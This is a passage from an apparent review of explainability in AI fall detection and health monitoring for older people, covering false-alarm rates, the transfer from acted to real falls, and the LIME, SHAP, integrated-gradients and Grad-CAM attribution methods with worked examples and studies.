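There is little research on older people's own views, and little of it concerns opacity. Ho describes studies in which older people wanted a say in what a system shares with their families and when it monitors them, but does not give the number of participants. In the English evaluation of home sensors, researchers mostly interviewed staff and other stakeholders. Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, reviewed 13 studies,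 of which one was qualitative. It had 14 participants: seven care staff, five relatives and two people with dementia.

The most relevant evidence suggests that opaque models are easier to accept in health care than in other fields. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in health care than elsewhere. Jovanovic calls for assisted-living systems that explain their decisions, but lists availability as a top concern of the people those systems serve. Older people may well object to opaque models as such, but too few researchers have asked them for us to claim that they do.

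The need for consent is only a weak reason to reject opaque models in particular. But it does call for what the guidelines call "communication", which means that someone explains the whole system plainly, including its error rates, and explains it again as the resident's condition changes. If a relative decides for her, the explanation should cover the burden on her as well as the relief for the relative.

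### Judging an alert

An operator who receives an alert has minutes to decide whether to telephone, send a responder or wait, and she is accountable for the result. She can decide responsibly only if she has reason to believe or doubt the alert. An opaque model gives her just the alert, so she has to follow or ignore it without such a reason.

How much she needs further grounds depends on how many alerts are false. A detector's specificity is the share of non-falls that it correctly leaves alone, and 99.9% sounds excellent. But a system that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, nearly all of them about minutes without a fall:

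$$1{,}440 \times (1 - 0.999) = 1.44 \text{ false alarms a day}$$

If the woman falls once in 200 days, the system raises 1.44 × 200 = 288 false alarms for each real fall. Even if it catches every fall, only 1 in 289 alerts, or about 0.35%, is real. At a specificity of 98%, she would have 29 false alarms a day, which fits the warning in *TaFall* (2026) that a 2% false-alarm rate can mean dozens of needless alerts.

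These figures depend on what one counts. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) also used one-minute windows, and found that only 1,170 of 10,050 contained enough movement for any of the algorithms it tested to mistake them for a fall. If the 99.9% applied only to such active minutes, the woman would have about 34 false alarms for each fall. Aderinola and colleagues add that a cluster of misclassified windows may produce only one alarm. Still, the simple sum roughly agrees with *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017), which reports 99.9% specificity for a worn sensor and 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour, or 1.2 to 3.6 a day.

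A much more encouraging figure comes from a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45.3% of alerts were real falls when ceiling-mounted depth cameras monitored seven residents. The percentage was this high mainly because the residents fell so often, 74 times in about 261 days of recording. It implies 86 alerts, 47 of them false, or one false alarm every five or six days. At the same false-alarm rate, a woman who falls once in 200 days would have 36 false alarms for each fall. If a supplier quoted the 45.3% to her council, the figure would be accurate but badly misleading.

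#### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex London argues that doctors can be justified in using a treatment without knowing why it works. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Relying on a theory can also harm patients, as when surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs, until trials showed it was false. London concludes that tested accuracy is a better basis for trust than an explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice".

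The Japanese study gives this argument some support. Two researchers reviewed all the video and counted 74 falls. The system had detected 39 of them and staff had recorded 21, although every fall staff recorded was real. Anyone who rejects such a system because it gives no reasons has to accept that human carers miss even more falls. Giving up opaque models altogether might also make fall detection worse, since Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2025), in *Fall Detection in Elderly People*, found that deep learning performed best among the methods they reviewed.

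But London's examples are treatments. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows from trials that it helps a good share of patients, whereas an operator may know from her detector's record that nearly all of its alerts are false. That record can justify installing the detector and a policy of telephoning after every alert, but it does not help her tell a given alert from the 288 others.

Telephoning after every alert may be good enough for many residents, but it has limits. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* (2025) names false alarms as a cause of distrust among users and caregivers, and a resident whose phone rings every night will soon want the sensor removed. A call is also of little help if the resident has dementia and cannot find the phone, or says she is fine while lying on the floor. The operator then has to decide whether to send someone based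 on the alert alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the wider debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks explanations. A fall detector is closer to an autonomous system when the resident cannot reliably say whether she needs help.

Hatherley and colleagues also reply that accurate outputs improve health only if people use them well. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it performs well. This aversion is more common when users find the algorithm opaque and after they have seen it make a mistake, as operators of fall detectors do every day.

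London also makes it a condition that developers test a system on the task it will perform, and in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Fall detectors do not yet meet this condition. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (2025), which covers hospitals and long-term care, concludes that the evidence does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries from falls. These outcomes are a slightly unfair test, because a detector reacts only after a fall. Time spent on the floor would be a better measure. Even so, few suppliers can show that their detector helps people, and they should be able to if they cite London to defend an opaque one.

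#### Would a confidence score do?

Perhaps the operator needs only a well-calibrated confidence score. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of alerts with a score of 0.2 turn out to be real falls. With such scores, the operator could deal with an alert at 0.2 before one at 0.003, which is a large improvement on a queue of identical warnings. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* (Aziz, Kaçmaz and Aladwani, 2026) lists calibration and the referral of uncertain cases to a human among the things that developers of connected medical devices should evaluate.

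However, a score is hard to combine with what the operator already knows. Suppose the 03:10 alert has a calibrated score of 0.2, and the woman's file records that she has a stomach bug. If the score comes mainly from her 50 minutes in the bathroom, the illness explains much of it and she is probably safe, but the illness hardly matters if the score comes mainly from the jolt at her wrist. The operator cannot tell from the score which signal contributed more.

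Calibration is also fragile. Aziz and colleagues describe how sensor placement, missing data and differences between sites can change a system's performance even when the model stays the same. Checking the scores in a new care home would take many real falls, which developers lack. Hatherley and colleagues also cite people's inability to reason with probabilities from AI systems as a well-known bias.

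The carer's argument therefore holds in a modest form. A score can rank alerts, but an operator deciding how to act on one also benefits from a short local explanation that identifies the sensor and time behind it, because she can compare this with what she knows about the resident. She mostly needs evidence about the resident rather than an account of how the network works, and one line about the bathroom may be enough. Experiments are needed to test whether operators make better decisions with such explanations.

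### Faults that nobody notices

A monitoring model can fail on people who move differently from those in its training data, even if its test results were excellent. When the model is opaque, nobody can inspect it beforehand and see that it relies on a pattern these people do not show, so the fault may stay hidden until someone is harmed.

Fall detection is a good test of this argument because many developers train their models on acted falls. Volunteers know they are about to fall and usually land on something soft. *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) describes "intent-to-fall" cues in acted falls and body mechanics that differ from those of frail older adults.

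#### From acted falls to real ones

Bagalà and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of fall-detection algorithms on real falls. They tested 13 published algorithms, most of which had done very well on acted falls, on 29 real falls, mainly by people with a rare brain disease that causes frequent falling. On average, the algorithms detected 57% of the falls. Over a day's recording from each of three patients, they raised between 3 and 85 false alarms. The algorithm with the best balance between detection and false alarms had scored 100% on both falls and non-falls in its developers' own tests. It detected 83% of the real falls and raised about five false alarms a day, compared with the 0.6 a day its developers had reported.

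Later work confirmed the pattern but also suggested that more realistic simulated falls help. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 22 articles and noted that detectors developed in the laboratory perform poorly on real-world data. The worn sensor with 99.9% specificity did better. Its developers had modelled their laboratory falls on the most common circumstances of real falls in older adults, and it detected eight of ten real falls, though ten are too few to settle much.

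The newest comparison of this kind is from August 2026. Aderinola and colleagues trained six models on 465 acted falls by 14 people and then tested them, without any adjustment, on 150 real falls by 54 people. They report F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are real) with recall R (the share of falls detected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Model | F1, acted falls | F1, real falls | Acted falls detected | Real falls detected |
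|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 99% | 37% |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 99% | 36% |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 95% | 24% |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 94% | 48% |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 97% | 67% |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 97% | 67% |

Mantis, a pretrained network, was the best model on acted falls but missed nearly two-thirds of the real ones. Its alarms were still fairly reliable, with a precision of 0.79. It had learned to recognise acted falls and detected only the real falls that resembled them. A care home using it would have seen few false alarms and might have been very satisfied with it despite the missed falls.

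Developing a detector on acted falls can also leave it prone to false alarms. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) developed two conventional detectors, a hand-written rule and a trained classifier, on thermal recordings of laboratory falls. Both caught nearly every laboratory fall by people who were not in the development recordings, but in a lived-in bedroom they raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day.

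#### Is opacity to blame?

These results show that faults go unnoticed, but not that opacity is the reason. The algorithms that Bagalà and colleagues tested also failed, although they were simple thresholds that anyone could read. Several required the person to be lying flat after the impact, but people had actually landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table. This flaw became apparent only when the algorithms were tested on real falls.

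In a more recent example, Junca and Junca also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that analyses short thermal clips according to written instructions. One instruction stated that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. With that instruction, the model recognised four of the nine staged falls visible to the bedroom camera. Without it, the model recognised all nine, but also began to mistake deliberate lying down for a fall. Although the instruction was in plain English, only testing revealed that it caused the model to miss falls.

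The remedy also depends more on data than on making the model interpretable. When Aderinola and colleagues trained Mantis on real falls instead, it detected 89% of the real falls by people who were not in its training data. This evidence supports London's view that testing a model on the right people matters more than understanding how it works.

Inspecting a model can still help, because it can show where the model is likely to fail before anyone gets hurt. FallLM turns each three-second window into a few symbols, one of which records whether the impact was low, medium or high. When it was trained on acted falls, all its leading fall patterns contained a high impact (more than 2.5 g). From these patterns, an engineer could have predicted that the model would miss soft falls. When it was trained on real falls, the leading patterns also included medium impacts. FallLM is a research probe and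 raises too many false alarms for home use, but it shows what a global explanation can add to a test score.

Vulnerability strengthens this argument most, because the people for whom a missed fall is most dangerous are also the hardest to test on. Of the 13 dementia studies that Khanna and colleagues reviewed, six used only healthy adults or students. One reported 100% accuracy after seven people in their twenties acted out 35 falls. In a Turkish nursing home, researchers fitted radar for 13 residents on a floor where most people had dementia. The residents had only one fall in three months, which the radar detected. Kamo and colleagues had data on 74 falls but, for good ethical reasons, excluded people with severe dementia and anyone who could not give informed consent.

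Ordinary use will not make up for the missing tests, because a resident with advanced dementia is unlikely to complain that the system missed her fall, and staff in the Japanese home recorded fewer than a third of the falls seen on video. London prefers tested accuracy to explanations, but systems have hardly been tested on residents like her yet. A care home that wants to monitor them should ask the supplier for a global explanation of what the model treats as a fall. Its nurses could then judge whether the system would raise an alarm for someone who slides slowly out of a wheelchair.

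## Scores that show which sensor data drove an alert

To find out which sensor was behind the 03:10 alert, an operator needs feature attribution, the type of post-hoc explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the model's output. Four methods recur in research on health monitoring: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They define contribution differently, so two of them can give different scores for the same alert even if both work as designed.

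Suppose the model uses data from a bathroom motion sensor, a wrist sensor and a front-door sensor. Its alarm score is 0.10 with no evidence from that night, 0.30 with the bathroom motion alone, 0.40 with the wrist spike alone and 0.90 with both. The front-door sensor does not change the score in any combination. Separately, the bathroom motion adds 0.20 and the wrist spike adds 0.30, but together they add 0.80. The extra 0.30 comes from the combination, and an attribution method needs a rule for dividing it.

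Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the method represents "no evidence" by replacing the night's readings with stand-ins, such as typical values from other nights. The choice of stand-in affects the scores.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for models that are too complex to describe as a whole but may behave simply near the case in question. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

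$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where f is the opaque model, x is the case, and g is usually a weighted sum. The first term measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f for inputs near x, and π sets how much each of those inputs counts. Ω penalises complexity, for example by ruling out more than ten non-zero weights.

To explain a 3-second window from the wrist sensor with LIME, an engineer could cut it into 30 slices of a tenth of a second. A program then makes 5,000 copies of the window, sets a random selection of slices in each copy to a flat 1 g, and runs the fall detector on every copy. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original window and σ is a width the engineer chooses. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per slice to the detector's outputs, using these weights. Each slice's coefficient is its LIME score. A positive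 score means that, for windows like this one, the alarm score tends to be higher when the slice is left unchanged.

LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a large set of decision trees as well as on a neural network. The time it takes depends on how fast the model runs. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain one output of a model with 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes. A detector that takes in 300 numbers should be closer to the lower figure, and an operator could wait that long.

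The scores depend on σ. Without the front door, the 03:10 example has only four combinations of signals. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives the bathroom 0.35 and the wrist 0.45. If each missing signal instead reduces a combination's weight to a quarter, the scores rise to 0.44 and 0.54, because the fit then depends mostly on cases in which the other signal is present. Both pairs are correct for their σ, but an operator who receives one pair cannot tell which σ produced it.

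LIME can also fail to find a good explanation. If the model's output is strongly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it well, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Some behaviour also doesn't depend on any one slice of the input. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which can't be explained by switching patches of the picture on and off. A heart monitor that responds to uneven spacing between beats could pose a similar problem. The scores are also uncertain because the program draws its copies at random, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates.

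### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses an idea from game theory. When several players earn a payoff together, the Shapley value gives each player the average of what they add, taken over every order in which the players could have joined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players and the model's output as the payoff. The value of input i is

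$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all inputs, S is a group of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the 03:10 alert, the front-door sensor adds nothing wherever it joins, so its value is 0 and only two orders matter.

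| Order of joining | Bathroom adds | Wrist adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, then wrist | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Wrist, then bathroom | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average | **0.35** | **0.45** |

With the base of 0.10, the values sum to the alarm score:

$$0.10 + 0.35 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.90$$

The bathroom and wrist values match the equally weighted LIME scores only because at most two signals matter here. If three or more mattered, the two methods would generally give different scores.

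Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to LIME, whose weights rest on rules of thumb and need not sum to the output. But the proof applies only once someone has decided what v(S) means.

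A Shapley value of 0.45 for the wrist does not mean that there is a 45% chance that the woman fell, or that the jolt caused anything. It is also easy to misread as the amount by which the alarm score would drop without the wrist signal. An operator who wants to ignore the bathroom signal because the woman has a stomach bug might subtract its 0.35 from the score of 0.90 and get 0.55, which is above an alarm threshold of 0.5. But the model's score for the wrist spike alone is 0.40, below the threshold. The Shapley values split the 0.30 from the combination equally between the two signals, so the subtraction removes only half of it. The operator cannot tell from the two values that part of the score came from the combination. Developers can compute separate scores for pairs of inputs, but the operator then has more numbers to read.

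The stand-ins for missing signals can also distort the scores. In principle, v(S) is the model's average output over cases that match the known signals. Because that average is hard to compute, many programs draw the missing signals as if they were independent of the known ones. A program may then combine 50 minutes of bathroom motion with the wrist signal of someone asleep in bed. That cannot happen when a woman lives alone and wears her sensor, and a network's output for an impossible night is a poor guide to its output for real ones.

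Exact Shapley values are expensive because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Three sensors have 8, but the 300 readings in one window have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum, much like LIME. Instead of letting the engineer choose the weights, it gives a combination with s of the M inputs present a weight of

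$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The fit gives the most weight to combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that a fit with these weights over all combinations yields exactly the Shapley values. There are faster versions for decision trees and neural networks.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, so it works only on models that have gradients, such as neural networks. Training a network also requires gradients, so the software to compute them is already available.

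A gradient taken only at the input can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of x. A fall detector's score might likewise stop rising once a jolt exceeds 3 g. A 5 g jolt would then have a gradient of zero even if it had set off the alarm.

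Their solution is to start from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of a signal, and add up the gradients on a straight line from there to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. The program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, so it runs the network far fewer times than LIME does with 5,000 copies. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores add up to this difference, and to use more points if they don't.

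#### Choosing a baseline

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Choosing a baseline for an accelerometer is harder because the sensor measures 1 g at rest and 0 g in free fall. If a network takes in the raw magnitude, an engineer who uses a row of zeros, the equivalent of a black image, is comparing the woman's night with three seconds of free fall.

A flat line at 1 g makes more sense as a baseline, but any reading that equals it scores zero, because the first factor in the formula, x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>, is then zero. Suppose the network raised the alarm partly because the wrist lay still after the jolt. The sensor reads 1 g during those seconds, so their scores are about zero however heavily the network relied on them. With a recording of ordinary walking as the baseline, the same seconds could get high scores. A supplier who shows such scores to a care provider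 should therefore also state the baseline.

Integrated gradients and SHAP can also disagree when both use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives the first input the whole score, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

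The paper that introduced integrated gradients argued that it is the only method of its family that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under different sets of conditions. Like the SHAP proof, these results may help a developer choose a method, but they don't settle which baseline to use.

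### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, or gradient-weighted class activation mapping, produces a heat map instead of a list of contributions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks that classify images, but it also works on time series. In a convolutional network, each filter in the last convolutional layer yields a series A<sup>k</sup> with one value for each position t in the window. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the alarm score y over all Z positions in that series, which gives the filter a weight:

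$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_t \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_t}$$

It then adds up the weighted series and sets negative values to zero:

$$L_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_t\Big)$$

A high value of L at one position means that filters that raise the alarm score were strongly active there. The values do not sum to the alarm score, so they show where in the window the evidence is concentrated but not how much each part added to the score.

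Grad-CAM needs the least computation of the four methods, just one run of the network and part of a backward pass, but its map is coarse. If a network halves the length of its series four times, a window of 300 readings shrinks to about 19 positions, each covering at least 0.16 seconds. The last layer also has no record of which sensor a peak came from when the network mixes the wrist and bathroom signals in its first layer.

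Because Grad-CAM discards negative values, it does not show evidence against an alarm. If the woman walked back to bed after the jolt, the walking may have lowered the alarm score, but those seconds would look the same on the map as seconds that made no difference. SHAP and integrated gradients would give the walking negative values.

### What the scores pointed to in studies of worn sensors

Studies that explain activity recognition with worn sensors usually report high accuracy. One by Bijalwan and colleagues, described in a review by Kundu and colleagues, reached about 98.7% on seven activities in the researchers' own data set. The review does not give the participants' ages. LIME scores were highest for sensor angles and time, and lower for acceleration. Angles could plausibly distinguish climbing stairs from walking on level ground, but time is an odd feature for such a model to rely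 on. One possible reason is that participants did the activities in a fixed order. If so, the model would be less accurate in a home, where people do not follow a set order. An engineer could find this kind of fault from attribution scores even when accuracy is high.

Other results are harder to interpret. For XTinyHAR, a small network for worn sensors with over 98% accuracy, integrated gradients gave high scores to the stretches of data with the most movement. Kundu and colleagues report this as a sign that the network relies on meaningful motion. But with a baseline close to rest, the method multiplies each gradient by the size of the movement, so these stretches tend to score highly anyway.

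The best evidence on older people concerns the risk of future falls, not the detection of falls as they happen. *Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment* (Samdani, Khan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies with 5,484 participants in total. Most groups had a mean age above 70. Seven studies used motion sensors, and two used only clinical tests and questionnaires. Accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99%, but none of the researchers tested their model on data from another site.

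Three of the 11 studies used SHAP, and others relied on decision rules or the weights of simple models. The inputs that came up most often were walking speed, stride length, variation in stride timing, earlier falls, and the Timed Up and Go test, in which a person stands up from a chair, walks a short distance and sits down again. Samdani and colleagues take this as support for risk factors that clinicians already know. That support is limited because most of the researchers chose the inputs themselves, so the scores could only rank factors that clinicians would recognise. Researchers also used the Timed Up and Go test both as an input and to define who was at risk, so a high importance score for the test is partly circular in any study that did both.

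In one SHAP study in the review, Sato and colleagues found that walking speed mattered most to the model's fall predictions for people who walked robustly, but fear of falling mattered more for cautious walkers. A physiotherapist might want to treat a cautious walker's fear first, but the scores cannot show that this would prevent falls, because they describe how the model predicts falls and not what causes them.

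Only two of the 11 studies explained both individual cases and the model as a whole. In one, Mishra and colleagues used SHAP to show which factors raised or lowered the predicted risk of particular people living in institutions. A nurse in a care home needs this kind of result for each resident.

### Heart signals

Heart recordings are a good test for attribution because cardiologists know what many disorders look like in them. In atrial fibrillation, for example, the beats are irregular and the P wave, a small bump before each beat, is missing.

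Luo, Taleban and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explainable AI for ECG-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to the same network. They used 5,830 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from portable single-lead devices. Most lasted 30 to 60 seconds. When the network labelled a recording as atrial fibrillation, it was right 91.3% of the time, and it found 88.7% of all cases. The researchers left out noisy recordings and other irregular rhythms, both of which a home monitor would have to handle. They do not report the patients' ages.

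A 30-second recording at 300 readings a second has 9,000 points, and LIME and SHAP highlighted hundreds of them. Luo and colleagues judged this too fine-grained for clinicians, who compare whole beats, so they added up the scores within each interval between consecutive beats. They coloured each interval red if it counted towards atrial fibrillation and blue if it counted towards a normal rhythm. Within the beats, Grad-CAM highlighted regions including the one where the P wave should be. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned to respond to the missing wave.

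That reading is plausible, but the map only marks a place in the signal. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Signal or noise?* about the T wave, which follows each beat. If a map highlights the T wave, the network may have relied on its height, its shape or its distance from the start of the beat, and these can have different medical meanings. Similarly, a highlighted stretch before the beat could reflect the missing P wave or the fine ripples that often replace it.

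In a much larger study, Arends and colleagues trained 90 networks to recognise nine heart findings, using 873,710 hospital ECGs from 192,257 patients with a mean age of 60.9. They then computed maps with 12 attribution methods. The networks separated the classes very well, scoring above 0.95 where guessing would score 0.5. Yet methods of different types often gave very different maps for the same recording, so a map from a single method partly reflects the supplier's choice of method.

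In most of this research, few people other than the developers judge the explanations. Luo and colleagues compared their maps with textbook criteria but report no ratings by cardiologists. According to *ECG-XPLAIM* (2025), a review of explanation methods in cardiology found that 11% of studies involved clinicians as experts and 43% did not assess the explanations at all. When clinicians take part, they may not be independent. *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* (2026) uses Grad-CAM on recordings of a disorder caused by an extra electrical pathway in the heart, and the cardiologist who reviewed the maps was a co-author.

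### Brain signals, cameras and radar

There is much less work on brain signals. Kundu and colleagues describe a study by Hussain and colleagues that used LIME to explain how a set of decision trees recognised activities from an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain signals from the scalp. In one example, the model correctly identified that a person was working. LIME gave the highest scores, up to 36%, to gamma waves, the fastest rhythms that such studies usually measure. Slower beta waves from the middle of the head counted against the label.

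The researchers thought this fitted what neuroscientists know about demanding tasks. But muscles in the scalp, jaw and neck produce electrical activity at the same frequencies as gamma waves, so the model may have recognised work partly from tense muscles. A LIME score for "gamma" would look the same whether the signal came from brain or muscle. Hussain and colleagues also warn that the scores are unstable, since neighbouring electrodes pick up nearly the same signal and LIME can shift weight from one to another. The review gives neither the number of participants nor their ages, so this work provides little evidence about older people.

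Scores from camera data are more likely to be readable, because software can attach them to parts of the body. *Explainable Siamese Neural Networks for Detection of High Fall Risk Older Adults* (Kokkotis, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 44 people aged 55 to 80, half of them at high risk of falling. In a gait laboratory, ten cameras tracked 57 reflective markers on each person's body. The researchers turned the curves into one image per person and trained a network on these. The best version, which passed the network's output to a set of decision trees, was right 83.29% of the time.

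Grad-CAM highlighted both legs and the centre of mass, which the researchers say differ most between the two groups. But the images contained only the joint angles of the legs and the position of the centre of mass, so there was almost nothing else to highlight. Their observation about timing is more informative. In the person at high risk, the map was most uneven when weight came onto the foot and just before the foot left the floor, when balance is difficult. These interpretations of the maps are the researchers' own.

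The study is also small. Each test used only 11 people, so a single mistake changed the accuracy by nine percentage points. Kokkotis and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random splits of the same 44 people, which reduces the effect of a lucky split but does not add participants. They excluded people with mobility limitations or cognitive impairment, who make up much of the population that care homes would want to monitor.

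For radar, Kundu and colleagues mention maps built from plain gradients, a simpler technique that integrated gradients improves on. A moving body changes the frequency of the reflected waves, and software can plot these changes as an image with time on one axis and speed on the other. The maps highlight the parts of this image that affect the output most. An engineer can read a bright patch as a fast movement at a particular time, but the resident's daughter probably couldn't interpret it.

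### Scores that mean nothing to a carer

Suppose the dashboard showed the operator a score of 0.21 for "accelerometer channel 2, second 1.4". To interpret it, she would have to know which direction channel 2 measures, how the resident was wearing the sensor, and what a wrist normally does at that point in a fall. Hardly anyone who answers alarms at night could work this out, even if the score were correct.

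Published results often rank sensor inputs by their importance to the model. *A Feature Engineering Method for Smartphone-Based Fall Detection* (2025) applies SHAP to two fall detectors and lists "me_z2", "sd_z2" and "k_y2" among the most important inputs. Kundu and colleagues describe a study of smartphone data in which the dominant inputs are "features 0–4". *Explainable Machine Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Auxetic cTPU Knee-Worn Sensors* (2026) cites a comparison of 16,500 trained models in which one axis of the gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation, was consistently the most informative input. A manufacturer could use that result to decide which sensors to keep in a cheaper device, but it would not help a carer.

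How readable SHAP scores are depends on the model's inputs. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Falls* (2026) applies SHAP to fall prediction for older hospital patients, using 17 items from their records. Dizziness, a fall in the past three months and the use of a walking aid raised the predicted risk. So did having fewer than two tubes, such as drips or catheters; patients with several tubes rarely get out of bed. A nurse can understand these factors and check them at the bedside, but deep networks that take raw signals have no such named inputs.

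Grouping the scores helps somewhat. The supplier could add up the scores of all 300 wrist readings and show the operator a single figure for the wrist, as Luo and colleagues did for heartbeats. But the total can hide useful detail. A wrist score of 0.45 might consist of 0.60 for the jolt and −0.15 for movement afterwards, and the operator would want to know that the woman was moving. With SHAP, the sum of the values for single readings may also differ from the value calculated by treating the wrist sensor as one input.

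Researchers in assisted living have tried other ways of organising the scores. *Trustworthy insights* (2023) proposes a hierarchy of SHAP scores that starts with the whole system and then narrows by accuracy, activity type and time period. *Enhancing Explainability in Ambient Assisted Living Systems* (Kasirajan, Azhar and Turner, 2025) combines Grad-CAM with other visualisations. Some researchers who work with home sensors turn the scores into sentences.

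Even with readable labels, the operator may not be able to tell what happened. If the dashboard showed "wrist jolt 0.45, time in bathroom 0.35", she would understand it and could compare it with what she knows about the woman's illness. But a fall and a hand knocking against the basin can both produce a jolt, and the model might give them the same score, so she would still have to telephone to find out which it was.

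## Explanations in sentences, rules and what-if cases

Software can turn attribution scores into ordinary language. Researchers have tried this mostly in homes with door, motion and appliance sensors, where each signal already has a plain name such as "fridge door open". For the 03:10 alert, the operator could get any of three kinds of text:

| Form | Text for the 03:10 alert |
|---|---|
| Sentence | The system raised the alarm because the bathroom sensor had recorded movement for 50 minutes and the wrist sensor recorded a jolt. |
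| Rule | If movement in the bathroom lasts more than 40 minutes and the wrist sensor records a jolt, the system raises an alarm. |
| Counterfactual | The system would not have raised the alarm if the movement in the bathroom had stopped ten minutes earlier. |

The sentence lists the main evidence. According to the rule, this evidence is enough for an alarm whatever else happened that night. The counterfactual gives a change that would have prevented the alarm. These are different claims about the model, so each needs its own calculation.

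### Sentences about one woman's home

*Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of producing such text. The data came from CASAS, a research project that records sensor events in lived-in homes. In the home CASAS calls Milan, a woman lived with a pet, and her children sometimes visited. Twenty-eight motion sensors, three door sensors and two thermostats recorded events there over 92 days.

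Das and colleagues cut the recordings into 3,298 examples of ten activities. Each example is a table with 30 rows, one per minute, and 33 columns, one per sensor. They trained an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which processes the rows in order and carries a summary from each row to the next. Its average F1 score was 0.69, with 0.83 for sleeping and 0.48 for eating, so many of its labels were wrong.

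LIME and SHAP then scored each sensor at each minute. A program put the three highest-scoring readings into a template of the form "The activity is … because at [time] …, and [number] minutes later …". For one case of leaving home, the SHAP explanation listed the open front door at 14:01, no movement in the living room 13 minutes later, and the open front door again a minute after that.

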